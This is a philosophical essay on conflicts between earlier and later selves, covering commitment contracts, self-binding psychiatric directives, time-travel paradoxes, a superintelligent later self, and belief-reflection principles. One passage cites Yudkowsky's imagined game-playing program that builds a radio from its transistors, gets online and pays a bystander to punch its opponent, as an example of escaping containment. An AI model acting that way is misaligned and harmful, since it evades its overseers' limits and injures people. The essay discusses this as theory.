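Economists often treat willingness to sign such contracts as evidence that people know they have self-control problems. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members could choose \$80 with no conditions, or \$80 only if they visited the gym a minimum number of times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer cannot pay more, so it should appeal only to someone who wants to put pressure on her later self. Yet 64% chose it when the minimum was 8 visits, 49% when it was 12, and 32% when it was 16.

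The researchers then offered the same \$80 for going *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27% and 34% of members accepted. About half of those who committed to going more also committed to going less. A person who accepts both contracts can hardly be using both to control her later self. Carrera and colleagues found no sign that members had confused the two offers. They think that people are bad at judging what such contracts are worth, and that some tend to accept whatever new option they are offered.

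Members partly understood their own bias. In a separate test, they valued each additional visit prompted by an incentive at an average of \$1.78, beyond what they expected to earn from the incentive. But they underestimated the bias, acting as if they expected an average beta of 0.84 when the researchers estimated 0.55. When the researchers showed some members their past attendance and told them that people at this gym usually overestimated how often they would go, fewer of them wanted the contracts for more visits. This fits John's finding that people who understand their bias better are more cautious about signing.

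The contracts nevertheless increased attendance, with members randomly assigned to the 12-visit condition making 3.5 more visits on average. A penalty can evidently change a later self's behavior even when the earlier self had no good reason to impose it. But the researchers estimated that the people who chose that contract were \$18.69 worse off on average, judged by their own long-run interests, because so many would miss the target and lose the \$80.

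Practice may help people choose better. Carrera and colleagues cite the study of data-entry workers, in which signs of time-inconsistency predicted who would accept a penalty, but only after workers had used the contracts repeatedly. Most people in the Philippine trials were choosing an unfamiliar contract.

The gym study provides little evidence about evasion. It rewarded visits, so people could earn the reward without exercising much, and attendance figures don't show how hard they exercised. None of the four trials tested what a later self gains by knowing the plan perfectly. Researchers could test this by giving everyone a contract with the same loophole, reminding only some people of the contract's exact terms, and counting how many in each group used the loophole.

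### Treatment over one's own refusal

A saver can still break her contract if she accepts losing some money, but a *self-binding directive* allows other people to override the person who wrote it. Someone with bipolar disorder, which brings episodes of depression and mania, can write one while she is well. She describes the signs that an episode is beginning, such as several nights without sleep or a run of large purchases, and asks doctors to treat her when they appear, even if she refuses by then. Like the young Russian in Parfit's story, she relies on someone else to refuse her later self.

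Dutch law on compulsory psychiatric care provides for self-binding directives. The patient sets out when she wants doctors to step in and what they may do, and a judge decides whether to authorise compulsory treatment.

Gergel and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, surveyed people in the UK with the condition. Most supported the idea, chiefly because they thought illness distorted their thinking and made them behave in ways they would not otherwise choose. Those with doubts often worried about how a directive would work in practice. Some who rejected the idea defended the validity of their own thinking when unwell or feared that directives would violate their human rights.

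Those objections deserve an answer, because the woman refusing treatment is an adult and will have to undergo it herself. If doctors would respect the same refusal from a patient who had never written a directive, it isn't obvious why a document she signed last year should count against her. The problem is worst early in an episode, when a directive would be most useful. She wants doctors to act then, before the episode does serious damage, but she may still understand the decision and be able to give reasons for refusing.

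Supporters reply that the refusal is a symptom, and that doctors who override it are doing what the patient herself wants. This is more convincing than the young Russian's claim that the landowner would be somebody else, because a manic episode ends, whereas the landowner is not ill and may never return to socialism. A woman who has been through several episodes knows how they harm her, and can say after each one whether the doctors were right to step in. If she has agreed with them each time, she has good evidence that she will agree next time. Someone writing a directive after her first episode has much less evidence.

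However, a survey cannot settle the dispute, because people are more likely to complete one when they are fairly well, so it mostly records the earlier self's opinion of the later one. Schelling's doubt about Ahab applies even to the patient's gratitude afterwards, since the person giving thanks is no longer the person who objected.

A directive also needs a rule about when the patient can cancel it. If she can cancel it at any time, she can do so as soon as she becomes manic, but if she can never cancel it, she stays bound even when she changes her mind for good reasons. The rule could let her cancel it only while she is competent to make decisions about her treatment, but then its protection depends on who judges her competence, and early in an episode she may well be found competent.

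A patient who remembers her directive knows which signs her doctors will look for. She can claim to have slept, hide what she has bought, miss her appointments or leave town. Signs her family can see are harder to hide than signs she has to report. Still, mania may leave her too impatient or too sure of herself to try any of this.

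## When the later self travels back and the two meet

In an ordinary conflict the earlier self moves first, and the later self can never reply to her directly. Time travel would let her reply. Suppose that twenty years from now the drinker learns that the bottle she emptied into the sink was rare and worth more than her house. She goes back in a time machine to stop herself. The two are now in the same kitchen, and the older woman remembers being the younger one.

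Lewis (1976), in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, showed how to describe such a meeting without contradiction. He distinguished external time, which is time itself, from a traveller's personal time, which is roughly what her wristwatch measures. The evening happens once in external time but twice in the drinker's personal time, much as a railway that loops over itself passes the same trestle twice. The two women are stages of one person because, as with anyone's stages, memory and character carry over from each stage to the next, and each stage causes the next to be as it is.

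### One history

Lewis thought that the evening happens only once, rather than first without a visitor and then again with one. If the visitor is in the kitchen that evening, she was always there, and her younger self saw her.

The visitor remembers the whole encounter from her younger self's point of view. A grey-haired woman burst in at six o'clock, and she threw a saucepan of cold water in the woman's face and emptied the bottle while the woman wiped her eyes. Twenty years later she bursts in knowing about the water, and it hits her all the same. Perhaps she ducks the wrong way, or can't take her eyes off the bottle. If she had remembered the visitor stepping aside, she would step aside, and the memory might enable her to do it. She knows every surprise her younger self will try, but she will cope with each one exactly as well as she remembers her visitor coping.

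The younger self can't change the outcome either. The evening has only one ending, and she couldn't prevent it even if the visitor told her what it was. Her efforts still matter, since the whisky goes down the sink because she throws the water. Lewis pointed out that nobody can change the present or the future either, if that means making an event different from how it actually happens. People can only make things different from how they would otherwise have been, and both women do that.

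A more careful visitor could get the whisky without changing the past, because she remembers only what her younger self noticed. She would come at five, while the house was empty, pour the whisky into a flask and refill the bottle with cold tea. At ten past six the younger self would pour away the tea and spend the next twenty years believing she had got rid of the whisky.

Opposing a later self can help to produce him. *Time Travel Paradoxes* describes Robert Heinlein's story "By His Bootstraps", in which a man travels to the future and meets an older man whom he comes to distrust. He fetches supplies and returns to a date well before their meeting, intending to compete with the older man for control of that future, but the older man is his own later self.

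If the two women fought to the death, the younger one would have the advantage, because she can tell from the visitor's grey hair that she will survive the evening. The visitor has no such assurance. Brian Garrett makes a similar point with a joke in a journal issue marking fifty years of Lewis's paper (Garrett and Joaquin (2026), in *Introduction to the Special Issue*). Tim, a time traveller, has come to kill his grandfather. Over a few beers, he mentions that the family always joked that Gramps never got so much as a speeding ticket. Grandfather concludes that he will never have a criminal record, and shoots Tim. If the younger woman killed the visitor, however, she would learn how she herself was going to die.

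### What the visitor can do

In Lewis's paper, Tim travels to 1920, buys a rifle and lies in wait one winter day in 1921, meaning to kill Grandfather before Tim's father is conceived. He is an excellent shot and has a clear view. But Grandfather died in bed in 1957, so Tim will fail for some commonplace reason, such as a sudden noise or a loss of nerve.

Lewis held that Tim can kill Grandfather and also that he can't, because "can" means different things in the two claims. On his account, something can happen if it is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines which facts those are. Lewis could speak Finnish in the sense that his larynx and nervous system allowed it, unlike an ape's, but he couldn't work as a Finnish interpreter because he had never learned the language. Killing Grandfather is compatible with the facts about Tim's rifle and aim, but not with the fact that Grandfather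 died in 1957. Likewise, the visitor can save the whisky if we consider only her strength and the distance to the sink, but not if we include the fact that it went down the drain.

Kadri Vihvelin argued that a time traveller cannot kill her younger self, in the ordinary sense of "can". Vranas (2009) criticises her argument in *What time travelers may be able to do*, where he sets it out as two premises. The first is that someone cannot do a thing if she would fail however hard and however often she tried. The second is that a time traveller who tried to kill the baby she once was would always fail. Wasserman, writing in the anniversary issue, agrees with Vihvelin. He thinks that when people talk about what someone can do, they usually mean her real options, which are also the things they can blame her for not doing. A man who breaks a promise to walk across the room is at fault, but he can't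 be blamed for not walking across the ocean, because that was never an option.

The objection seems right about killing, but it doesn't extend to everything the visitor might attempt. She is bound to fail to kill her younger self because without the younger woman there would be no visitor. Garrett therefore counts only the facts that a traveller's existence depends on. If nobody shook Grandfather's hand in 1922, Tim won't shake it that year, but he can. The visitor would have existed even if the whisky had been saved, so by this standard she can save it and just doesn't. (Her reason for coming is less secure. If she had saved the bottle in front of her younger self, that woman would have needed some other reason to make the trip twenty years later.)

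Lewis and Vihvelin agree that travel into the past is possible and that the attack will fail, but they disagree about whether the failure shows a lack of ability. Loewenstein (2022), in *Against the Standard Solution to the Grandfather Paradox*, raises a different worry, asking how it can be unremarkable that every traveller who attacks her younger self fails. Part of the answer must be selection, since only people who survived their youth can make the attempt. Similarly, if someone interviewed a thousand people who had once played Russian roulette, all of them would report that the gun didn't go off.

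Smith (2026) thinks it is a mistake to ask what stops a traveller from changing the past. Nobody needs to explain why someone failed to put his shoes both in the cupboard and not in the cupboard, because that describes no possible action. Smith is right that no force is needed to prevent a contradiction. But we can still ask why the visitor didn't duck in time, and ordinary facts about water and reflexes will explain it.

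### Why attempt what one remembers failing at

A visitor who remembers getting soaked and losing the whisky seems to have no reason to travel back. Futility Closet's *Blind Date* describes a man whose older self appeared in his bedroom when he was ten and tried to shoot him, but the gun jammed. The man realises he must one day go back and make the attempt himself, and he can imagine being ashamed or angry enough to want to. But he already knows the gun will jam, so it is unclear why he would try. The page quotes an earlier paper by Smith, who calls such deeds "actions coming from nowhere" because nobody decides in the usual way to perform them.

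*Blind Date* sets aside amnesia and mistaken identity, which would easily explain the attempt, but other motives remain. The man might remember that the fright turned his life around and go back to give his younger self the same fright, though then he would be staging an attack, not trying to kill anyone. He might go back for another reason and lose his temper. Or he might doubt his memory, since he was only ten, and hope that the man in the bedroom was somebody else. Lewis's treatment of Tim allows for such doubts because it divides Tim's knowledge that he will fail into a belief he has as he waits with his rifle and the further fact that the belief is true. Only that further fact is incompatible with success. A traveller whose belief wavers can therefore still try in earnest, but one who is certain of every detail has very little reason to.

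### Deciding when one already knows what one will do

Gallow (2021), in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, considers what a rational person should do with information of this kind. He defends causal decision theory, which recommends the act that would bring about the best results, not one that is merely a sign of them. He argues that foreknowledge raises no new problem for this theory, though several philosophers have thought it does. He thinks some of the supposed counterexamples are harmless and others are old difficulties that also arise without foreknowledge.

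In one of Gallow's cases, someone can take either \$1 or \$100, and an oracle who has seen the future tells her that she will take the \$1. Gallow says she should take the \$100. If the oracle is right, she won't, but then she will have chosen badly, and the prediction doesn't excuse her. As she leans towards the \$100, she gains evidence that the oracle is mistaken or that she has misremembered the prophecy. She should therefore not take the prophecy for granted while she decides.

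Gallow's advice also applies to the man with the jammed gun. He should conclude that the trip isn't worth making and become less confident that the man in his bedroom was himself. If his memory is accurate, he will go anyway. A single consistent history can contain a futile attack, but the person who makes it either has some doubt about the past or is acting irrationally.

Suppose the visitor tells the younger woman that she will be drunk tomorrow night whatever happens to this bottle. Should she stop taking precautions? The philosopher Reuben Stern gives a similar case, in which an oracle tells a smoker that her lungs will blacken. He thinks she may as well enjoy her cigarettes. Gallow replies that the smoker knows that her lungs *will* blacken, but not that they will blacken *no matter what she does*. If nothing except smoking is likely to blacken them, smoking will be the cause, and she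 could have refrained. Likewise, if the visitor is telling the truth, the younger woman will be drunk tomorrow, but it may be because she gave up on her precautions tonight.

Good news can mislead in the same way. Gallow imagines a pauper who is about to go into battle with a 10% chance of surviving without armour and a 90% chance with it. Armour would cost his life savings. He values his life at 100 and his savings at 10, and an oracle tells him that he will survive. Let $c$ be his confidence that he will buy the armour. Causal decision theory then gives

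$$U(\text{buy})=100c+90(1-c)$$
$$U(\text{don't buy})=20c+110(1-c)$$

The 20 is the value of going without armour if he is in fact going to buy it, because his survival may then depend on the armour. If he is 90% sure that he will buy it, buying scores 99 and not buying scores 29. If he is only 10% sure, the scores are 91 and 101. Under the theory, he should therefore buy the armour if he is more than 20% sure that he will, and go without it if he is less sure than that. Gallow considers it a flaw that the advice depends on what he already expects to do, and would have him buy the armour regardless, but points out that the theory has the same flaw in cases with no oracle.

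The visitor is an oracle of this sort for the younger self, because her presence proves that the younger self will reach fifty. But the younger self may reach fifty only because she stops drinking a bottle a day, so she shouldn't conclude that the habit is safe.

### A history that can start again

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen proposed a model in which the past can change. Bernstein's *Ethical Puzzles of Time Travel* describes it as a growing block of reality measured against *hypertime*, a second dimension of time. A traveller who goes back erases everything between the date she reaches and the date she left, and the block then grows again from there. Bernstein's example is Meena, who regrets going to the Fyre Festival in 2017. She rewinds the block to the moment of her choice and doesn't buy the ticket. Both versions of 2017 occurred, one after the other in hypertime, so there is no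 contradiction.

In this world the visitor remembers an evening when nobody came. She knows that her younger self will get home at six and pour the whisky away at ten past. Until she interferes, she can rely on this about as well as on any memory, unless chance events turn out differently the second time. Once she speaks, she can't rely on her memory for what comes next, because no visitor came the first time, and she may be surprised by the saucepan of water. Her younger self can also no longer count on living to fifty, because the visitor could kill her.

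These two models suggest that the visitor never has both complete knowledge of the encounter and the power to use it to change events. In the fixed history she knows everything but can change nothing, while in the other model she can change things but has no memory of the encounter. Gallow similarly doubts that people in a changeable world have foreknowledge at all, since they may know only what *was* in their future at an earlier point in hypertime.

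The claim is true, but it offers the younger self little protection. It follows from what knowledge is, because if someone knows how an encounter will end, nobody will make it end differently. An opponent is helped by knowing what *would* happen if she did one thing or another, and she can know a great deal about that and still have the power to act on it. The visitor knows that the house is empty until six and where the spare key is. She can take the bottle at half past five, and it won't matter that her memory is useless from then on.

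An earlier self whose later self knows her plans is worst off when the later self can also try again. If the later self fails, she can go back to just before her first arrival, remembering how her younger self responded. Again leaving chance aside, events should match her memory as long as she repeats her first visit exactly. After enough attempts, she would know her younger self's likely reply to almost anything, while her younger self would still be meeting her for the first time.

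Another drawback for the visitor is that each trip erases everything that happened in the intervening years, including, as Bernstein notes, large numbers of people. She thinks small interventions that happen to prevent someone's conception are no riskier, morally, than leaving the house in the morning, which can also stop two future parents from meeting. But her comparison covers accidental side effects, and it is harder to accept for someone who knowingly erases twenty years to recover a bottle of whisky.

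Lewis allowed for another possibility, in which history branches and the traveller crosses from one branch to the other. The visitor could then save the whisky in the second branch, but in the first it would still have gone down the sink. Whether she helped or robbed the woman she met, that woman's future would no longer be the visitor's past.

### Who decides about the tattoo

Winning a fight doesn't settle whether one was entitled to start it. Bernstein imagines that a future version of you arrives and insists that you get a tattoo. You don't want one, and she means to force you. An appeal to personal autonomy doesn't obviously help, because both of you are you. (In a fixed history, her arm will give some idea of whether she succeeds, but not of whether she should.)

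Bernstein considers giving the future self the final say because that self may know more, for example that the tattoo will give you great pleasure and lead to friendships. She then offers a counterexample, which assumes for the sake of argument that a rational person may end his own life. Future Joe wants to do so by travelling back and removing his past self from existence. He knows that an apocalypse is near and that Past Joe's life will be full of suffering, yet it still seems wrong for him to do this to Past Joe by force. Future Joe's knowledge gives Past Joe a reason to listen, but it doesn't replace Past Joe's consent.

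Alternatively, both selves might have an equal claim, since the evening feels like the present to each. Bernstein compares this to *peer disagreement*, in which two equally competent people with the same evidence reach different conclusions. Each can give the other's opinion equal weight, more weight or no independent weight, and Bernstein leaves the choice to specialists. The comparison isn't close, because the future self has evidence that you lack, and even with the same evidence, the two of you might still want different things.

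Bernstein also mentions *time bias*, which is caring about an event differently because of when it happens. In a paper collected in *Time Travel* (Richmond 2022), Miller discusses the common preference for having pain behind one instead of ahead. If the future self already has the tattoo, the pain is behind her but still ahead of you. That is a reason to distrust her when she says the tattoo will be worth the pain, though the same bias may be making you exaggerate it.

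The last possibility is that the present self decides. Bernstein draws on the philosopher Tom Dougherty, who argues that present consent overrides past consent. Suppose you tell a friend on Tuesday to tattoo you on Thursday no matter what, because you always lose your nerve. If you beg her to stop on Thursday, Dougherty thinks she must. Bernstein suggests extending this to time travel, so that the self who didn't travel has the final say.

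This principle seems the best answer to the tattoo case, but it doesn't consistently favour either self. It protects the earlier self in the time traveller's case and the later self in the friend's. In both cases, somebody is about to do something to a person who is refusing it at that moment. The principle therefore makes it harder to justify advance directives that authorise treatment over a patient's refusal. It allows the drinker to pour the whisky away, because she did that herself and consented at the time, but it counts against her sister, who tomorrow evening will be keeping the drinker's bank card after she has asked for it back.

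## When the later self is far more intelligent

Suppose the drinker will have an operation tomorrow morning that makes her far more intelligent than anyone alive. By evening she will be a *transhuman self*, a later self with abilities far beyond the human range. She will want a whisky and will remember the whole plan.

A far more intelligent later self may work out things that the plan left open, though she knows no more of the plan itself than an ordinary later self with a perfect memory, who knows all of it. When the earlier self shuffled two tins with her eyes shut, neither she nor an ordinary later self could tell which one held the cabinet key. A far more intelligent one might realise that one tin had rattled differently. If she picks the right tin with probability $q$, the earlier self loses $10q$ on average. Once $q$ is above 0.6, the earlier self would do better to throw the key in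 the river, for a certain loss of 6.

Even that assumes that a locked cabinet will stop someone who has no key. The evasion cost of any device is the cost of the cheapest way around it. If $W$ is the set of ways that the later self can think of, and $c(w)$ is what each would cost her, then

$$e=\min_{w\in W}c(w)$$

A more intelligent later self can think of every method an ordinary one can and more, and having extra methods can never make the easiest one harder. She will probably also carry out the old methods more easily, except those that take up an evening she now has better uses for. In the earlier example, the later self valued the drink at 2.5 and put the inconvenience of walking to the shop at 3, so she stayed in. If she can now persuade a neighbour to bring a bottle round, at an inconvenience of 1, she will drink, and moving the shop further away would make no difference.

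### Predicting someone cleverer than oneself

Until now, the earlier self could choose a precaution by working out how her later self would respond to it. This goes wrong when the other person is much cleverer, as the novelist Vernor Vinge discovered. He had in mind a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, as a sequel to his "Bookworm, Run!", but never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

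Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an online reference article, explains the difficulty using Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves in order to build a program that played better than they did. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected that the programmers could have worked through the program's calculations on paper. In principle they could, but the game would have ended long before they finished. To predict her later self in the same way, the earlier self would have to do tonight all the thinking that her later self will do tomorrow.

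However, the programmers could predict that Deep Blue would probably win. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, with the probabilities an observer would give to Deep Blue's possible moves. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If RandomBlue makes a move she thought unlikely, she expects to win sooner, because it has probably blundered, but if Deep Blue makes the same move, she expects to do worse, because it has probably found something she missed.

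The sister who is keeping the drinker's bank card can reason in the same way. She can relax a little if an ordinary drinker stops asking for the card and starts rearranging the furniture, but she should worry more if the transhuman drinker does this.

Forecasts of this kind depend on knowing what the later self wants. If the operation might also change her values, the earlier self can still foresee some things, but fewer. Arbital gives the example of an alien machine with superconducting cables. Someone who found it could guess that the cables carried power without knowing what the power was for. Similarly, the transhuman self will probably want her bank card whatever her goals are, because money is useful for most goals.

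Greater intelligence makes no difference in a game simple enough for the weaker player to master. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that even a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategy. The earlier self would like tomorrow evening to be a game like that, but the real world allows moves she hasn't considered. Yudkowsky imagines a game-playing program that turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander \$20,000 to punch its opponent.

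The earlier self could even look directly at the flaw in her plan and not recognise it. Yudkowsky writes that somebody in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house would have understood a scheme to run river water over nearby surfaces, but a sketch of an air conditioner would have meant nothing to them, because they did not know the facts that make it work. She therefore needs some positive reason to believe that there is no way round her plan, beyond having tried and failed to think of one.

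### Which precautions still work

By that standard, rules that depend on willpower do badly. Schelling argued that Thanksgiving afternoon counted as evening, and a far cleverer smoker would have had better arguments. A limit of zero leaves less to argue about, but only shame enforces it, and someone who understood her own mind well enough might stop feeling ashamed. But the operation might improve her self-control. If it raised her beta from 0.5 to 1, the drink would be worth $10-15=-5$ to her at the moment of choice, and she would no longer want it. More self-control would not have helped the young Russian, because it would only have made the landowner he became pursue the estates more steadily.

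Contracts also get weaker. A \$5,000 forfeit won't deter someone who can earn it back in an afternoon. Schelling trusted the army to hold a recruit to his contract because it had its own interest in keeping him. But a very able recruit might be able to offer the army something it wanted more, and then both sides would agree to end the contract.

Human guardians have the same weakness, and the drinker can also persuade them. She split the combination of a safe among five friends, and any three shares open it. Before the operation, she had a 30% chance of persuading each friend, which gave her about a 16% chance of opening the safe. If the operation raises her chance with each friend to 80%, her chance of opening the safe rises to 94%. Friends she cannot reach would be better guardians than friends with strong characters.

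A time-lock puzzle, which makes the later self wait for a long calculation, depends on guesses about what she will be able to do. On a computer ten times as fast as the earlier self expected, a weekend's delay would last less than five hours. She might also find a quick way to factor large numbers, which would let her solve the puzzle at once, and no proof rules out such a method. She might even bypass the puzzle by cutting open the safe.

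Destroying something works better, because even a far more intelligent self can't recover whisky that has been poured down the drain. But the later self will settle for any drink, and a more capable self can find another one more easily. Destruction is most reliable when the thing destroyed has no substitute, such as the only copy of a letter. The young Russian's gift of land is an intermediate case. A capable enough landowner could make a fortune and buy his estates back, though the peasants would at least get the money.

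The earlier self can also cancel the operation, so that her later self won't have new abilities to use against this precaution. The later self could still book another operation the day after tomorrow, but until then she will have ordinary intelligence. Ordinary precautions might stop her, whereas they would probably fail if the operation went ahead. But by cancelling, the earlier self gives up everything else she could have done with the abilities, which is a large sacrifice when only a glass of whisky is at stake.

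### Why one might want to lose

Deep Blue's programmers wanted it to win, and it would have played worse if they had vetoed every move they didn't understand. Arbital applies the same reasoning to agents that build successors or modify themselves. Such an agent has to approve its successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will see, think or do. The drinker therefore has to judge the operation by her later self's goals and how well that self will reason. If she is satisfied with both, she has no reason to block her later self's actions just because they puzzle her.

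The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle in 1984 that makes this kind of trust precise. Write $Cr_0(A)$ for a person's present credence in a claim $A$, meaning how confident she is that it is true, and $Cr_1(A)$ for her credence at some later time. His *reflection principle* is

$$Cr_0\big(A\mid Cr_1(A)=x\big)=x$$

Given that the drinker's later credence in $A$ will be $x$, her credence now should also be $x$. If she learned that tomorrow she would be 90% sure that an occasional whisky does her no harm, she should be 90% sure of it tonight. If she thinks she is equally likely to be 90% sure or 30% sure tomorrow, she should be 60% sure tonight, which is the average.

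Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends a looser version that also covers people whose opinions are too vague to put a number on. It requires a person's present opinion to lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may later hold. His example is a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain at six in the evening and updates the forecast overnight. Suppose somebody studies the forecaster's procedures and finds that the eight o'clock forecast will be below 20% whatever data arrive in the night. Then something is clearly wrong with the evening forecast, and the forecaster can't dismiss this finding and still claim to be giving the best estimate available.

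A LessWrong post, *Your Future Self's Credences Should Be Unpredictable to You*, advises people to adopt now any conclusion they can foresee reaching, much as stock prices already reflect what traders expect to learn. One commenter replied that he wished to become an omniscient future self but couldn't do so by updating to match that self's beliefs. The drinker likewise can expect the operation to change her mind about many things without knowing in which direction, so the principle gives her hardly any new beliefs to adopt tonight.

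It does give her a reason to leave questions of fact open in her plans. If she is avoiding whisky only because she thinks it is damaging her liver, she could forbid herself to drink *while it is damaging her liver* and let her better-informed later self decide whether it is. The drawback, as with an exemption for illness, is that a later self who just wants a drink will say her liver is fine.

### Drugs, forgetting and persuasion

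The reflection principle fails for anyone who expects something to interfere with her reasoning. The philosopher David Christensen imagined a drug called LSQ, which makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she is about to take it should not believe now that she can fly. Forgetting causes a similar problem. A woman eating spaghetti tonight may know that she will later forget this dinner and remember only that she has spaghetti for one dinner in ten. She shouldn't lower her confidence that she is eating spaghetti to 10% now.

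*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects these and other counterexamples and limits when the principle applies. A person must obey it only if she is certain that the evidence her later self acts on will be true and that she will respond to it by *conditionalizing*. To conditionalize, after learning $E$ and nothing more, is to adopt the confidence in $A$ that she previously had on the supposition that $E$ was true. LSQ violates the first condition if it gives people false evidence and the second if it distorts their reasoning.

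Hardly anyone can be certain of either condition, so Briggs also gives a version for people with doubts:

$$Cr_0\big(A\mid Cr_1(A)=x\big)=x-D_x$$

Here $D_x$ is the amount by which she expects a later credence of $x$ to exceed, on average, what true evidence would support. It is negative if she expects to be underconfident. In an example Briggs takes from Patrick Maher, a magician called Persi is about to tell her how a fair coin landed. There is a 90% chance that he knows and a 10% chance that he is guessing, but he is so eloquent that she will be completely convinced either way. If he says heads, the chance that he is right is $0.9+0.05=0.95$. She will be 100% sure, so $D_x$ is 0.05. She should now be 95% confident of heads on the supposition that she will end up certain of it.

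The drinker can use the same formula. Suppose she is now 30% confident that an occasional whisky is harmless, and considers the possibility that she will be 99% confident after the operation. She thinks there would be an 80% chance that this confidence came from sound reasoning and a 20% chance that the surgeons had accidentally impaired her reasoning about alcohol, in which case it would be no evidence either way. Then $D_x=0.2\times(0.99-0.3)=0.138$, and supposing she does become 99% confident, she should now be about 85% confident. This is far closer to her later self's opinion than to her current one, even though she has real doubts about the surgeons.

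It is hard to say how large $D_x$ should be for a transhuman self, because intelligent people do not always reason honestly. A brilliant person who wants a drink may be better than anyone else at finding reasons to have one. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher Adam Elga places people's past and future selves between experts, who deserve complete deference, and fools, who deserve none. A more intelligent later self would usually belong closer to the experts, but she might be her own Persi on a subject where she is tempted.

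Van Fraassen allows no exceptions to the principle. He thinks that people who seem rational in violating it fall into two groups. Some expect to lose the ability to form opinions, and the principle doesn't apply to them, just as it doesn't apply to someone who expects to be dead. When Ulysses hears the Sirens and begs to steer for the rocks, he may not be expressing an opinion of his own. Others will still be in control of their minds, and they should commit themselves to changing their minds only for good reasons. Van Fraassen imagines a scientist who discovers that belief in philosophical materialism is due to a dietary deficiency, and that she is going to have the deficiency. He thinks that, since she has been warned, she should take care not to be taken in rather than predict that she will become a materialist.

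This is good advice as long as she can follow it. Van Fraassen himself raises the awkward case of someone who drinks heavily at dinner and then declares that he is fit to drive home. If his companions may say that this isn't really his opinion, an earlier self could say the same about any later opinion she dislikes. Briggs's version seems more useful, because it requires the earlier self to estimate how likely the error is and how large. It also explains why the earlier self is not contradicting herself. Anyone who violates the reflection principle will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose her money, but Briggs argues that this shows only self-doubt, which is often justified. In any case, an earlier self can hardly claim that a transhuman later self has impaired judgment when that later self will think better than she ever has.

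### Why values are different

Briggs describes an agnostic deciding whether to enrol at William James University, where all the professors think people may choose what to believe. She is 90% sure that she will come to believe in God if she goes there. Whether she should let this influence her now depends on what she thinks the university does to people. It might corrupt their judgement, make them sensitive to evidence they used to miss, or do some of each. Someone considering radical enhancement faces the same uncertainty.

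But the agnostic's case involves a question of fact, which her later self may be better placed to answer. Suppose the transhuman drinker, by contrast, knows exactly how whisky harms her liver and worries her sister, and no longer cares about either. Her preference is evidence of what she wants now, but it is evidence about what her earlier self should want only if there are truths about what is worth caring about and greater intelligence helps people find them. Someone who believes both may have to defer to her later self on values too, while someone who doubts either can defer on every question of fact and still try to stop her.

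Van Fraassen would extend the principle to values anyway. In his example, a boy called Pierino treats one block as worth three marbles and knows that in a year he will treat one marble as worth three blocks. A trader sells him one block for three marbles today and sells the marbles back next year for nine blocks. Pierino ends up with the same marbles and eight fewer blocks, although each trade seemed fair to him when he made it. Van Fraassen concludes that Pierino's present rate of exchange must lie within the range of rates he thinks he may later have.

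The example does show that Pierino is managing his affairs badly. But he could avoid the loss without starting to love marbles today, by refusing to trade with somebody who plans to come back next year. The younger and older Pierino both have a reason to avoid giving away eight blocks, whichever toy they prefer. This gives them a reason to coordinate, but not for the younger one to adopt the older one's tastes.

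Deference does carry over when a preference changes only because the facts look different. A blog post called *Desire Reflection* derives a reflection principle for desire from the one for belief. Given that an option will seem desirable to degree $x$ later, it should seem desirable to degree $x$ now. The proof treats an option's later desirability as its present desirability updated on new evidence. This fits a woman who stops wanting oysters after learning that they are contaminated, but not one who stops valuing honesty for its own sake without learning anything new.

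### Whether she would survive the operation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks such an operation could be very good for the person who has it. In *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, he calls someone posthuman if their health, thinking or emotional life greatly exceeds what humans can reach without new technology. People already value being healthy, thinking clearly and enjoying music, and would usually like a little more of each. Bostrom sees no reason why further improvement should stop being valuable at the limits of human biology. He also thinks a person could survive the change, much as a child survives growing up.

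Nicholas Agar replies in *Humanity's End* that much of what people value is valuable to them as humans. He has no objection to moderate improvements, but someone enhanced far beyond the human range might find her old friendships dull and her proudest achievements trivial. She could remember everything she did before her enhancement without caring about it as she once did. On Parfit's view, this would weaken her connection to her earlier self even if she forgot nothing, because connections include lasting desires and character traits as well as memories. Growing up involves some of the same loss. Few adults regret that they no longer care about their sandcastles, but we can't ask their childhood selves whether they would have minded.

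If Agar is right, the earlier self has more to defend than her views on whisky. But fighting the transhuman self after the operation would be an odd way to defend it, because most of what Agar values would already be gone. His argument supports cancelling the operation or choosing a smaller one.

In *Artificial You*, Susan Schneider asks whether a person who became far more intelligent would still exist to benefit from the change. Many enthusiasts for enhancement think a person is a pattern, something like the program her brain runs. Schneider points out that, on this view, a large enough change to the pattern should produce a different person. An operation meant to improve someone's life might therefore end it, and nobody knows how much change would be too much. Making the changes gradually may not solve the problem, since many small steps can add up to a different pattern.

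The doubt about survival affects what the earlier self may do. Cancelling the operation takes nothing from the transhuman self, who will then never exist. But if she has the operation and sets traps for whoever wakes up, she may be trapping a stranger she has brought into the world.

### Choosing a life one can't imagine

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* that people cannot make some choices by asking what the result would be like for them. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. All the vampires say that they love it and that no human could understand what it is like. Paul calls an experience transformative when it both teaches a person something she could learn only by having it and changes what she cares about. She thinks having a first child is often transformative.

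*L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) explains that it seems natural to justify a choice by combining how likely each outcome is with how much one values it. Paul's difficulty is with the values, and it applies to the drinker, who can't judge how good life as a transhuman self would be by imagining it, for much the same reason that Vinge couldn't write his story. Paul suggests that people can still make such choices by asking whether they want to discover who they will become.

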